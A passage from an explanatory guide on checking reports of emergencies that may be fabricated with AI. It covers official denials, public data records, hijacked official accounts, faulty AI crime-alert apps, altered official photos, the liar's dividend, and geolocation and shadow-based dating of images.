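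Owusu had also listed what looked wrong in the picture. The light was too intense, a hole in the foreground didn't fit the scene, and the fallen stones looked "oddly fresh". A nearby house seemed to be in the wrong place, and the usual metal fence was missing. She said none of these details proved anything alone, and the last two help only someone who knows the spot. A more careful forger would have put the house and the fence in the right places, which would have shortened the list but not changed the engineers' answer.

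Inspecting the bridge tests the claim of a collapse directly. If the bridge is standing, every picture of its collapse that night is false or misattributed, including any more convincing ones made later. An analyst who works from pictures has to assess each new one separately, and still does not learn whether the bridge is damaged.

The authority's answer is this strong only when the claim concerns a place that someone can examine completely. Santa Ana's police found no viper, but they could have missed one hidden in a hedge. If they had an even chance of missing a real viper, finding nothing was only twice as likely without a viper there as with one (a likelihood ratio of 2). The Irish police could not inspect every driveway in County Wexford for a man in a striped hat, and they checked the images instead.

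An authority's confirmation also settles less than its denial, because a video of a real event can still be fake. On 2 February 2026 a 95-metre bridge under construction in Jiangsu province, China, collapsed into the Tongyu River and killed five people. The next day a user of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a video that supposedly showed the moment of collapse, and it gathered more than 10,000 likes. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a check by a project at the University of Hong Kong, concluded that someone had probably generated it from a photograph taken during construction. A television station in Inner Mongolia had already used parts of it in a news segment. A call to the authorities in Jiangsu would have confirmed the collapse and the deaths, but it would not have shown that the video was fake. To verify the video, the station's staff needed to find out who had filmed it and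 from where.

### Records that anyone can consult

Sometimes nobody answers the phone, or the official who does has no information yet. Anyone can still check instruments run by public bodies and volunteers, which publish their readings automatically.

| Record | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake catalogues | an earthquake that people felt, in a well-monitored country | a bomb, since a blast above ground passes little energy into the earth |
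| NASA's satellite fire map | a large fire that burned for many hours under clear skies | a short fire between satellite passes, or one under cloud |
| Flight tracking sites | the crash of an airliner that the site shows landing normally | anything involving military aircraft, which can fly without broadcasting their position |
| Rain, river and tide gauges | a flood from a storm or high tide near the gauge | a burst water main |
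| Road cameras and live train data | a blocked road or line on which traffic is moving | damage that vehicles can still pass |

Earthquake catalogues are the most complete of these. The survey locates 200 to 300 British earthquakes a year, and people feel only 20 to 30 of them, according to Central FM's *3.3-magnitude quake shakes homes and wakes people up in the North West*. Since the instruments detect about ten times as many earthquakes as people feel, it would be very surprising if a felt British earthquake were missing from the catalogue. In Lancashire the catalogue explained the "explosion" near Carnforth but contained no information about the bridge.

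Genuine catalogues can give different figures for the same earthquake. The survey's first notice, reproduced in the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025), gave a magnitude of 3.3, and the current entry gives 3.2. Earthquake Tracker, a website that republishes American data, lists the event as magnitude 3.4, at a depth of 10 km instead of 3 km, with an epicentre about 6 km from the British one. The nearest station used in the American calculation was roughly 135 km from the epicentre, so the American depth is approximate. Anyone comparing the two should check that the time and region match, and expect the other figures to differ a little.

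The satellite fire map can miss fires that burn between satellite passes. Its sharpest instruments have a resolution of about 375 metres and cover most places twice a day, in the early afternoon and in the small hours. A blaze at the hospital in Linhe that started at six in the evening and was out by nine could have left no trace on the map. Steelworks and gas flares also show up as hot spots, so a hot spot in an industrial district doesn't confirm an explosion there.

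Flight data can confirm that planes were landing at an airport, but not that the scene in an image is real. In 2024, people shared AI images of aircraft landing among flames at Beirut. Airliners were still landing there, so a reader who looked up the flights would have found them.

News coverage and gauge records can both help check a reported flood. On 30 November 2026 an account on X posted a video of deep floodwater in downtown San Francisco, near the Transamerica Pyramid. Lead Stories, the fact-checking site that had tested the Pentagon picture, noted a day later that no established news outlet had reported a flood there. Its other evidence concerned the video itself, including an AI label on a TikTok copy. If a real flood beside that landmark had a 98% chance of making the news within a day, the lack of coverage was 50 times likelier if there was no flood (100% against 2%). That is as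 strong as a fire service's denial. In a remote village, the lack of coverage might have been almost no evidence. The city's tide gauge and rainfall records offer a further check that doesn't depend on reporters.

Traffic data can seem to confirm a fabricated event when the fabrication itself caused the disruption. Network Rail publishes a live feed of train movements, which several websites turn into public timetables. Someone who saw the picture of Carlisle Bridge at one in the morning and looked up the trains would have found none crossing it, but they had stopped because of the picture. Police cars outside a school, a closed road or an entry in an emergency call log can mislead in the same way, so a checker has to find out why each is there before counting it as corroboration.

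### Recognising a genuine account or website

Most people see official denials as social media posts, and a checkmark is a poor guide to whether such a post is genuine. In May 2023, the fake Bloomberg Feed account had a checkmark, while the Pentagon police account did not. X now gives government bodies a grey checkmark, which is better evidence than the blue one that anyone can buy, but many small fire departments and rail operators don't have it.

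A more reliable method is to start from the organisation's website and follow its link to the account, because an impostor who links to the real website can't make it link back. If the account name listed there differs by even one letter, the post is not from the organisation.

The website then has to be checked too. Only American public bodies can register a .gov address, and .gov.uk and .police.uk are similarly restricted in Britain. These endings count only when they come at the end of the site's name, just before the first single slash. An address that begins with the name of a police force but ends in an unrelated .com belongs to whoever registered the .com. Network Rail uses .co.uk, which is open to anyone, so it is safer to reach the website of a body like that through a government page that links to it or an address saved earlier.

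An account's history is weaker evidence. A fire service's account usually has years of routine posts about things like smoke alarms, so an account created last week is suspicious. But the makers of the "Louisiana News" page posted ordinary stories for weeks before using it to spread a hoax.

Even a genuine account can carry a false message. On 25 June 2026 someone hacked the X account of the Sacramento fire department and posted a video with the claim that there had been a terror attack near Levi's Stadium (Firehouse's *Sacramento, CA, Fire Official Confirms X Account Hacked* (2026)). The account would have passed every test in the paragraphs above. The table of who would know is more useful here, because the stadium is in Santa Clara, nearly 140 km from Sacramento and under a different fire department. A reader could have looked there for the same news. For a claim that serious, it is worth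 taking an extra minute to check with a second official body on a separate channel.

### Answering a rumour

Public information officers speak for an agency in an emergency. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Essential Guide for Disaster Public Information Officers (PIOs)* (2026) advises them to tell people what they know, what they don't know, and how they are getting answers. It also advises them to watch the news and social media for false claims, correct those claims promptly, and admit when they need more information.

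At 10:15, twelve minutes before the joint denial, Hiner could have written: "We have seen a report of an explosion near the Pentagon. We have had no emergency calls and sent no crews. We are checking with the Pentagon's police." All of that was true, and nobody else had to approve it. CDC also wants officers to clear messages with their leaders and coordinate them with other agencies, which takes time. To reduce the delay, it recommends that agencies agree beforehand who leads on each subject, so that the others only have to repeat the lead agency's message.

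No agency can answer every rumour. *Weathering Extremes*, a Center for Climate and Security toolkit for emergency managers, proposes sorting rumours by how immediate, widespread and severe they are. Ellison and Newell (2026), in *Keeping Safe from Fires and Liars*, attribute the toolkit to Jennie King and argue that a false claim's effect matters more than the motive of the person who shares it. A rumour about an evacuation route is severe even if few people have seen it, because false reports about routes and shelters can send people into danger (PreventionWeb, *Misinformation and disinformation*). The Lancaster picture needed an answer within minutes, however few people had seen it, because trains were running. A joking reply to the Cat in the Hat could wait, even though it had millions of viewers.

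Claire Wardle of First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists, advised them in 2018 to wait until a rumour had spread beyond the group where it began, because an early debunking can introduce it to people who would never have seen it. Emergency services can mostly avoid this problem. A fire service, for example, can reply to those who ask and post publicly only when the questions multiply. Once a correction is worth publishing, *The Debunking Handbook* (2020), by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues, recommends stating the true fact first, mentioning the false claim once with a warning, explaining why it is wrong, and repeating the fact. In Lancaster, the correction would say "Carlisle Bridge is undamaged and trains are running" before mentioning a picture.

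Advice to the public often starts with the image rather than the event. The State of Indiana tells residents to look for mismatched earrings, blurry teeth, stiff faces and skin that is too smooth. These signs may help with a fake portrait, but they don't apply to a picture of a bridge. Its other suggestions, to look for verified times and source information and to follow trusted agencies, apply to any kind of event.

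Some of the guidance covers work done before or after a rumour. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Tactical Responses to False and Misleading Information* separates preventive measures from reactive ones, which include fact-checking and debunking. *Harmful information in disasters*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), adds rules for passing a rumour up the chain of command and a review once the crisis is over. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025) recommends that agencies publish their own photographs with signed provenance records. Network Rail could have done that with a picture of the intact bridge.

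These recommendations rest mostly on experience, and there is little evidence on whether agencies that follow them handle fabricated events better. The volume of rumours is a harder problem. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours about disasters now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, and that the confusion slows relief. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, the US disaster agency FEMA put its replies to rumours on one public web page so that its staff did not have to answer the same question on every platform. Such a page is most useful when each entry states when it was last checked and by whom.

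## When official sources are slow, impersonated, wrong or untruthful

In the earlier examples, a fire service's denial had a likelihood ratio of 50 because the service had checked the place and had no strong reason to lie. Official sources don't always meet those conditions, and people sometimes impersonate them. Several of the cases below involve no AI, but anyone checking a fabricated event could run into the same problems.

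### Hawaii's false missile alert

The false missile alert that reached phones across Hawaii on 13 January 2018 was sent over the official system by an officer whose job was to send alerts, so checking its source would not have exposed the mistake.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks. At 8:05 a.m., just after a change of shift, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone to the warning officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack. The officer at the alert terminal later stated that he had heard only that sentence. He chose the live alert from a menu that also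 listed the test versions. The software asked him to confirm, in the same words it used for tests, and he clicked yes. His colleagues knew it was an exercise, but the agency didn't require a second person to approve an alert.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:08 | The sender's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert was live |
| 8:10 | The agency's director and US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, agree that there has been no launch |
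| 8:12 | The agency stops the system from repeating the alert, which does not correct messages already on people's phones |
| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweets that it is a false alarm |
| 8:20 | The agency posts the same on Twitter |
| 8:23 | Pacific Command emails a denial to the media |
| 8:30 | The agency phones FEMA about sending a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

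The agency therefore knew by 8:10 that the alert was false, but took another 35 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received it. It had no procedure for a false alert. Staff told county agencies and broadcasters until 8:26, then met to discuss the correction. They called FEMA to ask whether it fitted a particular category of alert, and settled the question in 45 seconds once they got through. FEMA's approval wasn't necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). Writing and sending the message took 14 minutes more. The governor retweeted the agency's post at 8:24, and later said he would have done so sooner if he had known his Twitter password.

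People could not reliably check by phoning the agency, because its lines were congested and some calls never got through. Gabbard instead asked the Hawaii National Guard, which had reportedly confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no launch. Pacific Command pointed out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the record of an April 2018 hearing, that the state cannot detect a missile launch itself. The state agency only passes on warnings from the military. Pacific Command's statement that it had "detected no ballistic missile threat" was the best evidence available to the public that morning, and it came 22 minutes before the formal correction.

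Other apparent confirmations seem to have followed from the same mistaken alert. Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled at the hearing that one television station had shown a banner reading "PACOM confirms", although there was no launch for Pacific Command (PACOM) to confirm. Sirens also sounded at Pearl Harbor, and workers left the base. A resident might have counted these as three more pieces of evidence of a launch.

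Even an honest agency's alert can be more likely wrong than right if the event is rare enough. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a missile attack that sets off an alert, and a 1 in 50 chance of a mistaken alert. When an alert arrives, the odds that it is real are

0.001 / 0.02 = 1/20

or a probability of about 5%. Those figures are invented, but 5% would still be ample reason to take shelter, which costs little. People can look for a second authority once they are inside. Time also helps, because a missile from North Korea would have needed roughly twenty minutes to reach Hawaii. By 8:45 it would already have landed.

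Hawaii's agency has since required two officers to approve every alert and test, and has written a correction template. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony for the FCC, McGinnis (2018) recommended that agencies correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it, as well as by other means.

### The SEC's hijacked account

On 9 January 2024, at 4:11 p.m. Eastern time, an intruder using the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The account was genuine, unlike the Bloomberg Feed account in the Pentagon case.

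The intruder used a "SIM swap", getting a phone company to move the number linked to the SEC's X account to a different device, and could then reset the account's password. The agency reports that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, had been off since July 2023 (SEC, 2024). X had disabled it at the staff's request because they were having trouble logging in. Turning it back on might not have stopped the intruder, who would also have received any code sent by text message.

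At 4:26 SEC staff posted a warning from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, but they did not post one from the hijacked account until 4:42. For 16 minutes two genuine official accounts contradicted each other, and readers could not tell from X alone which one the intruder controlled.

Readers could check the post against the SEC's website, where the agency publishes its decisions before repeating them on social media. The lack of an announcement there was strong evidence against the post. If 95% of real approvals were on the site by the time the SEC posted about them, the announcement would be missing for 5% of true posts and all false ones, so its absence would be 20 times likelier with a false post. The same check would have helped with other hijacked accounts if the organisation also published on its website first. It would not help, for example, with a fire service that posts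 on X first and updates its website the next morning.

The false post was also plausible, since the SEC was due to decide that week, and it did approve the funds the next day. Someone who judged the post only by whether it sounded likely, or who asked a well-informed friend, would have believed it.

### Crime alerts that no police force sent

Some false reports look official because they are built from official material. In July 2026 a crime app told people in Waco, Texas, that an officer had been injured in a shooting, when the police were holding a training exercise. According to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*, the app had merged traffic from a back channel used for the exercise with the main police channel and reported the exercise as a real attack.

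Apps of this kind pick up police and fire radio, turn the speech into text with one AI program, and use another to write a short alert. Mistakes can occur at each step. One such app, CrimeRadar, sent out a false alert about a school shooting. Its software had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at", according to an explanation from the app's maker quoted by Audacy, a radio company. Officers say "show me out at" to tell a dispatcher that they have arrived somewhere and left the car.

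CrimeRadar also reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 one morning in December 2025. Columbia's police said the app had drawn on radio traffic from several other counties, according to KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). The exact age and time made the alert look well sourced, and may have been accurate for an event elsewhere. About seven weeks later, an app reported another exercise, in Frederick, Colorado, as a "commercial blaze" downtown, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026).

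Nobody in these cases meant to deceive anyone, so looking for a hoaxer or a motive would not have helped. Listening to the radio traffic would not have helped much either, because a person who tuned in to the Waco exercise might have heard officers describe a shooting and wrongly taken it as confirmation. Randy Sutton, a retired police lieutenant, told KXXV that even ordinary scanner traffic is only a first report and often wrong. Residents needed to ask the police department, which could tell them it was an exercise, through a phone number or website they had found themselves.

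Emergency calls can be fake. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that people increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects for "swatting", reporting an invented shooting or bomb threat so that armed police rush to an address. Such a call adds an entry to the same kind of list that Captain Hiner consulted in Arlington and brings real police cars to the street. Fake calls matter little for a large explosion, which hundreds of people would report. They matter more for an event that only one person might plausibly report, such as a gunman inside a house, where the evidence has to come from officers who have gone inside.

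### Official pictures altered with AI

Official bodies can also publish pictures that are not faithful records. In June 2026 the Vancouver police posted a photograph of drugs and cash seized near a transit station. X labelled it "made with AI", and its $50 notes appeared to show the number 20. Steacy (2026) reports in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash* that the same post on Facebook had no label, and that one commenter asked whether the police were faking evidence.

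A police spokesman said the department had used software to remove the names of the accused. The department deleted the picture and posted the original, cropped to leave out the names. The explanation is plausible because some AI editing tools redraw the whole picture when a user asks for one small change, which could alter banknotes the user did not mean to change. Cropping would have avoided that risk. The department did not answer when Steacy asked whether it had a policy on using AI, or whether such pictures could damage public trust.

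The arrests and the seizure were real as far as anyone has shown, so this was an altered picture of a real event. But the banknotes in it were the software's output, so counting them could not confirm the $3,000 that the police reported.

The White House deliberately made a more consequential change to a photograph. On 22 January 2026 its X account posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, apparently weeping as an officer led her away. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. According to Fortune (2026), the account of Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original photograph, in which Levy Armstrong was not crying. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of editing.

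When Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, asked about the picture, the White House sent him a spokesperson's post that ended "The memes will continue" (quoted in Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester*). That amounts to calling the picture a joke that nobody should take as a record. The defence is weak for a realistic picture of a real arrest, captioned as an announcement of it. It would be reasonable for the AI picture of President Trump as a Jedi that official accounts posted in 2025, because nobody would mistake that for a photograph.

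A reader could check the picture against sources that did not depend on the White House press team. Noem's copy was the quickest, although it came from the same government. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told The Intercept (2026) that he was present and that she was calm. As her lawyer he had an interest in defending her, but the original photograph supports his account. The next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Associated Press, 2026), which had not passed through the government.

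The Iranian embassy's fake backpack picture and the Israeli military's old missile footage are similar wartime examples. Checkers need to ask who took a government's picture, where the original is, and whether someone outside that government recorded the same scene, as they would for anyone else's picture.

### Denials from an interested party

A government that has lost a ship or bombed the wrong building has a reason to deny it. Its denial is therefore weaker evidence than a fire service's, even if its officials know exactly what happened.

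Suppose a government denies 90% of false reports that the enemy has hit one of its bases, and also 45% of true ones. The likelihood ratio against the event is 90/45, or 2, where the fire service's was 50. Someone who starts with the same odds of 1 to 4 gets

1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

Odds of 1 to 8 mean there is still roughly a 1 in 9 chance (11%) that the base was hit after the government's denial, which is high enough to justify looking further. The fire service's denial lowered the same person's estimate from 20% to 0.5%. If a government denies every reported hit, true or false, the ratio is 1 and its denials carry no information.

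If the defence ministry, the army and an embassy all deny the strike, they are probably following one instruction, so the probability that it happened stays close to 11%. If their denials were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability would be about 3%. A reporter at the base can provide independent evidence. If a view of undamaged buildings is 20 times likelier when there was no strike, the odds of a strike fall from 1:8 to 1:160, or about 0.6%.

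An official admission that embarrasses a government is far stronger evidence than a denial that serves its interests. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Ukrainian airliner crashed just after taking off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, and then the armed forces admitted that they had shot it down by mistake. The denials were weak evidence because they could be expected whether or not a missile had hit the plane. The admission was strong evidence because a government would hardly ever admit to shooting down a plane if it had not done so.

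The same reasoning applies to claims of success. In the dispute over whether Iran had hit the USS Abraham Lincoln, both sides had an interest in the answer. A satellite image from a third party would be better evidence, as would a later sighting of the ship by people who worked for neither side.

### The liar's dividend

Because people know that fakes exist, an official can also deny a real event by claiming that a genuine recording of it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage gained this way the "liar's dividend." As the opening section's example showed, easily made fakes weaken even a genuine picture of an explosion as evidence, so anyone with a real explosion to hide benefits without having to make a fake.

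Officials made this argument before AI video was convincing. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered a question about police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Old photographs may well have been circulating, but that would not show that the recent ones were fake. That year President Bashar al-Assad of Syria also dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days".

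Both examples come from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which tested whether the tactic works in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. None of the four held or was running for office. Most participants read about the remark, and 3,467 saw it on video.

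In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no reply from the politician or an apparent reply calling the story fake. The reason given was either that it's so hard now to know what is true ("informational uncertainty") or that opponents were out to get the politician ("oppositional rallying"). Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change compared with no reply, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Political psychologists tend to call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

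| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Reply stressing uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | video | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| November 2022 | text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | video | no clear effect | +0.14 |
| All four, combined | text | +0.17 | +0.21 |

In the 2021 experiment, among people who read a text report of a scandal, about 44% opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who falsely claimed the report was fake. Opposition also fell among supporters of the other party, so the gain did not come only from loyal voters looking for an excuse.

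It is less clear that the politicians changed what people believed, since three experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. Schiff and colleagues then asked a plainer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician had stayed silent, 44% believed it, compared with 35% or 36% when the politician had claimed the story was fake. The researchers prefer the plainer question but advise caution, because the result depends on how people are asked. Some people may have believed the story and still liked the politician better for fighting back.

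The remaining experiment compared the claim of fakery with an apology and an ordinary denial. Calling the story fake earned the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than the ordinary denial. The dividend may therefore come largely from denying the story, and calling it fake is one way to do that. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

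The experiments in which false claims of fakery had little effect against real video are at least four years old. Between the first experiment and the last, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the only successful claim against a video came in the last one. Schiff and colleagues note that this experiment, in 2022, took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high, so they can't say whether the timing or the greater awareness of deepfakes made the difference. People now see convincing AI video routinely, which probably makes "that's a deepfake" easier to believe than it was in 2022. The experiments also dealt with politicians and embarrassing remarks. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the same researchers write that other public figures may also benefit from such claims. However, a general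 who calls footage of a strike fake might get a different reception.

Trust in video can also hurt honest officials. Viewers who believe a clip over the politician who calls it fake may believe a synthetic clip over the fire chief who correctly says that nothing happened.

### The White House window

A short video that spread at the start of September 2025 appeared to show someone throwing a small black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window of the White House. On 2 September the press office told several news outlets that it showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone", according to TIME's *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (2025).

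Hours later, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy showed President Trump a picture on his phone in the Oval Office. Trump blamed AI, saying the windows were heavy and sealed shut, according to Newsday. He then remarked, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The White House did not reply when the Associated Press asked about the two answers. The agency's report, *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* (Price, 2025), says only that the press team had seemed to confirm the video.

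The two answers don't deserve equal weight. Suppose a viewer thinks at first that the video is as likely to be real as fake, which is odds of 1 to 1. A press office would rarely explain an event by naming a contractor's maintenance work if no such work had happened, so let that answer be 20 times likelier if the video is real. The president's denial rested on a general belief about windows, and he had just said that he might blame AI for something real. Give it a ratio of 2 the other way:

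1 × 20 × 1/2 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 mean a probability of about 91% that the video is genuine. The ratio of 20 is the doubtful number, because a press officer might have seen the clip, assumed it was real and offered the most likely explanation without asking anyone. If the first answer was a guess like this, its ratio might be nearer 4, and the probability would drop to about 67%.

A reporter could find out which it was by asking the press office who had told it about the contractor, or by asking the contractor or whoever let the workers in. Someone could also check whether the window opens. None of these checks needs software, and any of them would provide better evidence than either of the White House's statements.

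## Checking the place, the time and other witnesses

When officials contradict each other, or are fighting a war, a checker can still compare a picture with the place and time in its caption. Newsroom teams such as BBC Verify do this, as do open-source investigators, who rely on public material such as posts, maps and satellite pictures. They usually start by looking for older copies of the picture, because that takes only a minute. Then they match the scene to a map, work out when the picture was taken, and look for other recordings of the same moment.

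### Older copies

A reverse image search starts from a picture instead of words. The search engine turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its shapes and colours, and returns pictures with similar lists. For a video, the checker runs the search on several still frames. Cropping, captions and mirroring can hide a match, so it helps to search with parts of a frame and a flipped copy too.

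If a video was posted before an event, it cannot show that event. On 3 March 2026 two drones attacked the US embassy in Riyadh and a small fire broke out. A video of a blaze then circulated as footage of the aftermath, but Full Fact's *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy* traced it to a YouTube post of 6 February. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that a clip supposedly filmed at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in England, on 13 November was older than the incident. Full Fact has also found a video of a 2015 warehouse fire in China with false captions at least three times, linking it to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, to Tel Aviv in October 2024, and to Tel Aviv again in 2026.

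The method also works on synthetic clips once they are old enough. In August 2026 an X account called "Iran Mil Updates" posted a video that supposedly showed Iran bombing Ben Gurion airport near Tel Aviv. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) found that the video was online before a missile-related incident at the airport and had visual errors typical of AI.

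Finding no older copy is much weaker evidence, because neither a newly generated fake nor a newly filmed genuine clip has one. Suppose half of all false clips are recycled and a search finds 80% of those. The search then finds nothing for 60% of false clips and for practically all genuine ones, so an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 100/60, or about 1.7, in favour of the clip being genuine. If AI becomes convenient enough that only a fifth of false clips are recycled, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Full Fact still found a good deal of recycled footage in the 2026 war, so the search is still worth the minute it takes.

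### Matching the scene to a map

Geolocation, or working out where someone took a picture, is much older than the internet. Frederick Cook claimed to have climbed Denali, the highest mountain in North America, in 1906, and offered a photograph of the summit as proof. According to *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), his claim collapsed partly because the photograph turned out to show a different mountain.

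Investigators look for features that are hard to move, such as rooflines, bridge piers, road junctions and hills, and search for them in maps, street-level photographs and satellite pictures. They then work out where the camera was. If a lamp post in the picture lines up with the corner of a tower behind it, the camera was somewhere on the line that runs through both on the map. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. Everything else in the picture should then match the view from that point.

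A single permanent feature that doesn't match the real place can be enough to reject a picture or video. In March 2026, a clip circulated that claimed to show an Iranian attack on Dubai airport, with the word "DUBAI" in large letters in front of the boarding area. Thai PBS compared the clip with Google Maps in *Viral video claiming Iranian attack on Dubai Airport confirmed as AI-generated* and found no such lettering there.

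Matching features prove much less, because a forger can start from a photograph of the right place. After an Israeli strike on the airport at Sanaa in Yemen, someone turned a genuine Reuters photograph of the scene into an AI video. Users often posted the two together with a credit to Reuters, which made the video look authentic, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI-generated video of attack on Sanaa airport based on genuine photo*. Comparing lines of sight can expose such a fake. Two people hardly ever hold their cameras at exactly the same spot, so if every lamp post lines up with the background identically in the photograph and in a frame of the video, one was probably made from the other.

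### Dating a scene by the sun

A shadow gives the height of the sun, since an object's height divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. For any place and date, that angle follows from

sin(angle) = sin(L) × sin(D) + cos(L) × cos(D) × cos(15° × h)

Here L is the latitude, D is the sun's position north (+) or south (−) of the equator on that date, and h is the number of hours before or after the sun's highest point. At Riyadh's airport on 8 October, L is 25° and D is about −6°. The sun is 59° high at its peak, around 11:40, and 36° high three hours later. A man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 1.1 metres at 11:40 and 2.4 metres at 14:40. If a video captioned "Riyadh, 14:40" shows people with shadows much shorter than themselves, the caption is wrong.

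Shadows can fit more than one time or date. The man's shadow is just as long at 8:40, although it points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. The sun is also 6° south of the equator around 5 March, and it returns to the same positions every year, so shadows can't show whether the month was October or March, or the year 2025 or 2026. Weather records, leaves on trees and half-finished buildings can narrow down the date.

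*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 automated method by Li and colleagues that calculates the sun's position from a single shadow and compares it with the position expected at the stated time and place. The method correctly flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs. A flag is stronger evidence when the method flags fewer genuine photographs. If it flags 10% of them, a falsified photograph is about nine times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one, but if it flags 30%, only about three times as likely. The method also does little to detect AI alterations to an otherwise genuine photograph, because the original shadows are still there. Added smoke, for example, may lack a shadow.

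### The Riyadh airport clip

On 8 October 2026 the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen, said they had fired two cruise missiles at King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh. The attack destroyed an airliner belonging to Saudia, Saudi Arabia's national airline. The same day an X account posted what it called new footage of the attack, in which a missile blows apart an airliner parked near a terminal.

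Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) describes how a fact-checker tested the clip. A news search found reports from around the world, with photographs and videos of a plume of smoke and smouldering wreckage, but none of the missile hitting the plane. The checker then compared the clip with a photograph of the wreck published by *The Telegraph*. In the photograph, the terminal had a different roofline and the plane stood at a different distance from the building. This comparison exposed the clip as fake, although five detection tools gave no strong sign of AI.

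In slow motion, the clip showed a small white service vehicle flying through the air, as flat as a cardboard cutout, and shrinking to about the size of a single body panel. Its yellow front really belonged to a lift behind it. That error suggests that someone used a program to animate an existing picture, because such a program has to estimate where one object ends and another begins. Real footage of the blast would have shown the vehicle and the lift as separate objects.

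The roofline and the position of the plane are the strongest evidence here, because a burning wreck would stay in the same part of the airport. The lack of other footage of the impact is weak evidence, because people usually start filming after they hear the explosion. Only three known recordings show the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001, even though New York is one of the most heavily filmed cities in the world. In Riyadh, a single security camera could have recorded the missile while hundreds of people filmed only the smoke.

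The time of the post could have supplied another test. X builds it into the number that identifies each post:

time = post number / 4,194,304 + 1,288,834,974,657

The result is in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The Riyadh post is number 2108220446525247578, which gives 15:38 UTC, or 6:38 p.m. in Riyadh, on 8 October. If the missiles had landed later, the clip could not have shown them landing. But a post time after the strike is weak evidence that a clip is real, since an AI clip takes only minutes to make.

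Other fakes of the same attack were circulating. Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026) covered AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport. A day later, in *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026), Full Fact judged that a clip of a missile hitting a plane there was made with AI.

### The Kerch bridge and the Riyadh tower

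On 16 November 2026 an Instagram account called Sueta posted a video of damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. The caption said that a drone attack had stopped all traffic, broken the road surface in at least two places and bent the arch over the shipping channel. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) compared the video with an Associated Press photograph of the bridge. The real crossing has a road bridge and a railway bridge side by side. In the video, the railway bridge had the wrong structure and seemed to be built for cars. The damage also changed from one shot to the next. The wrong structure would have been enough to show that the video was fake, but it also carried a Google watermark.

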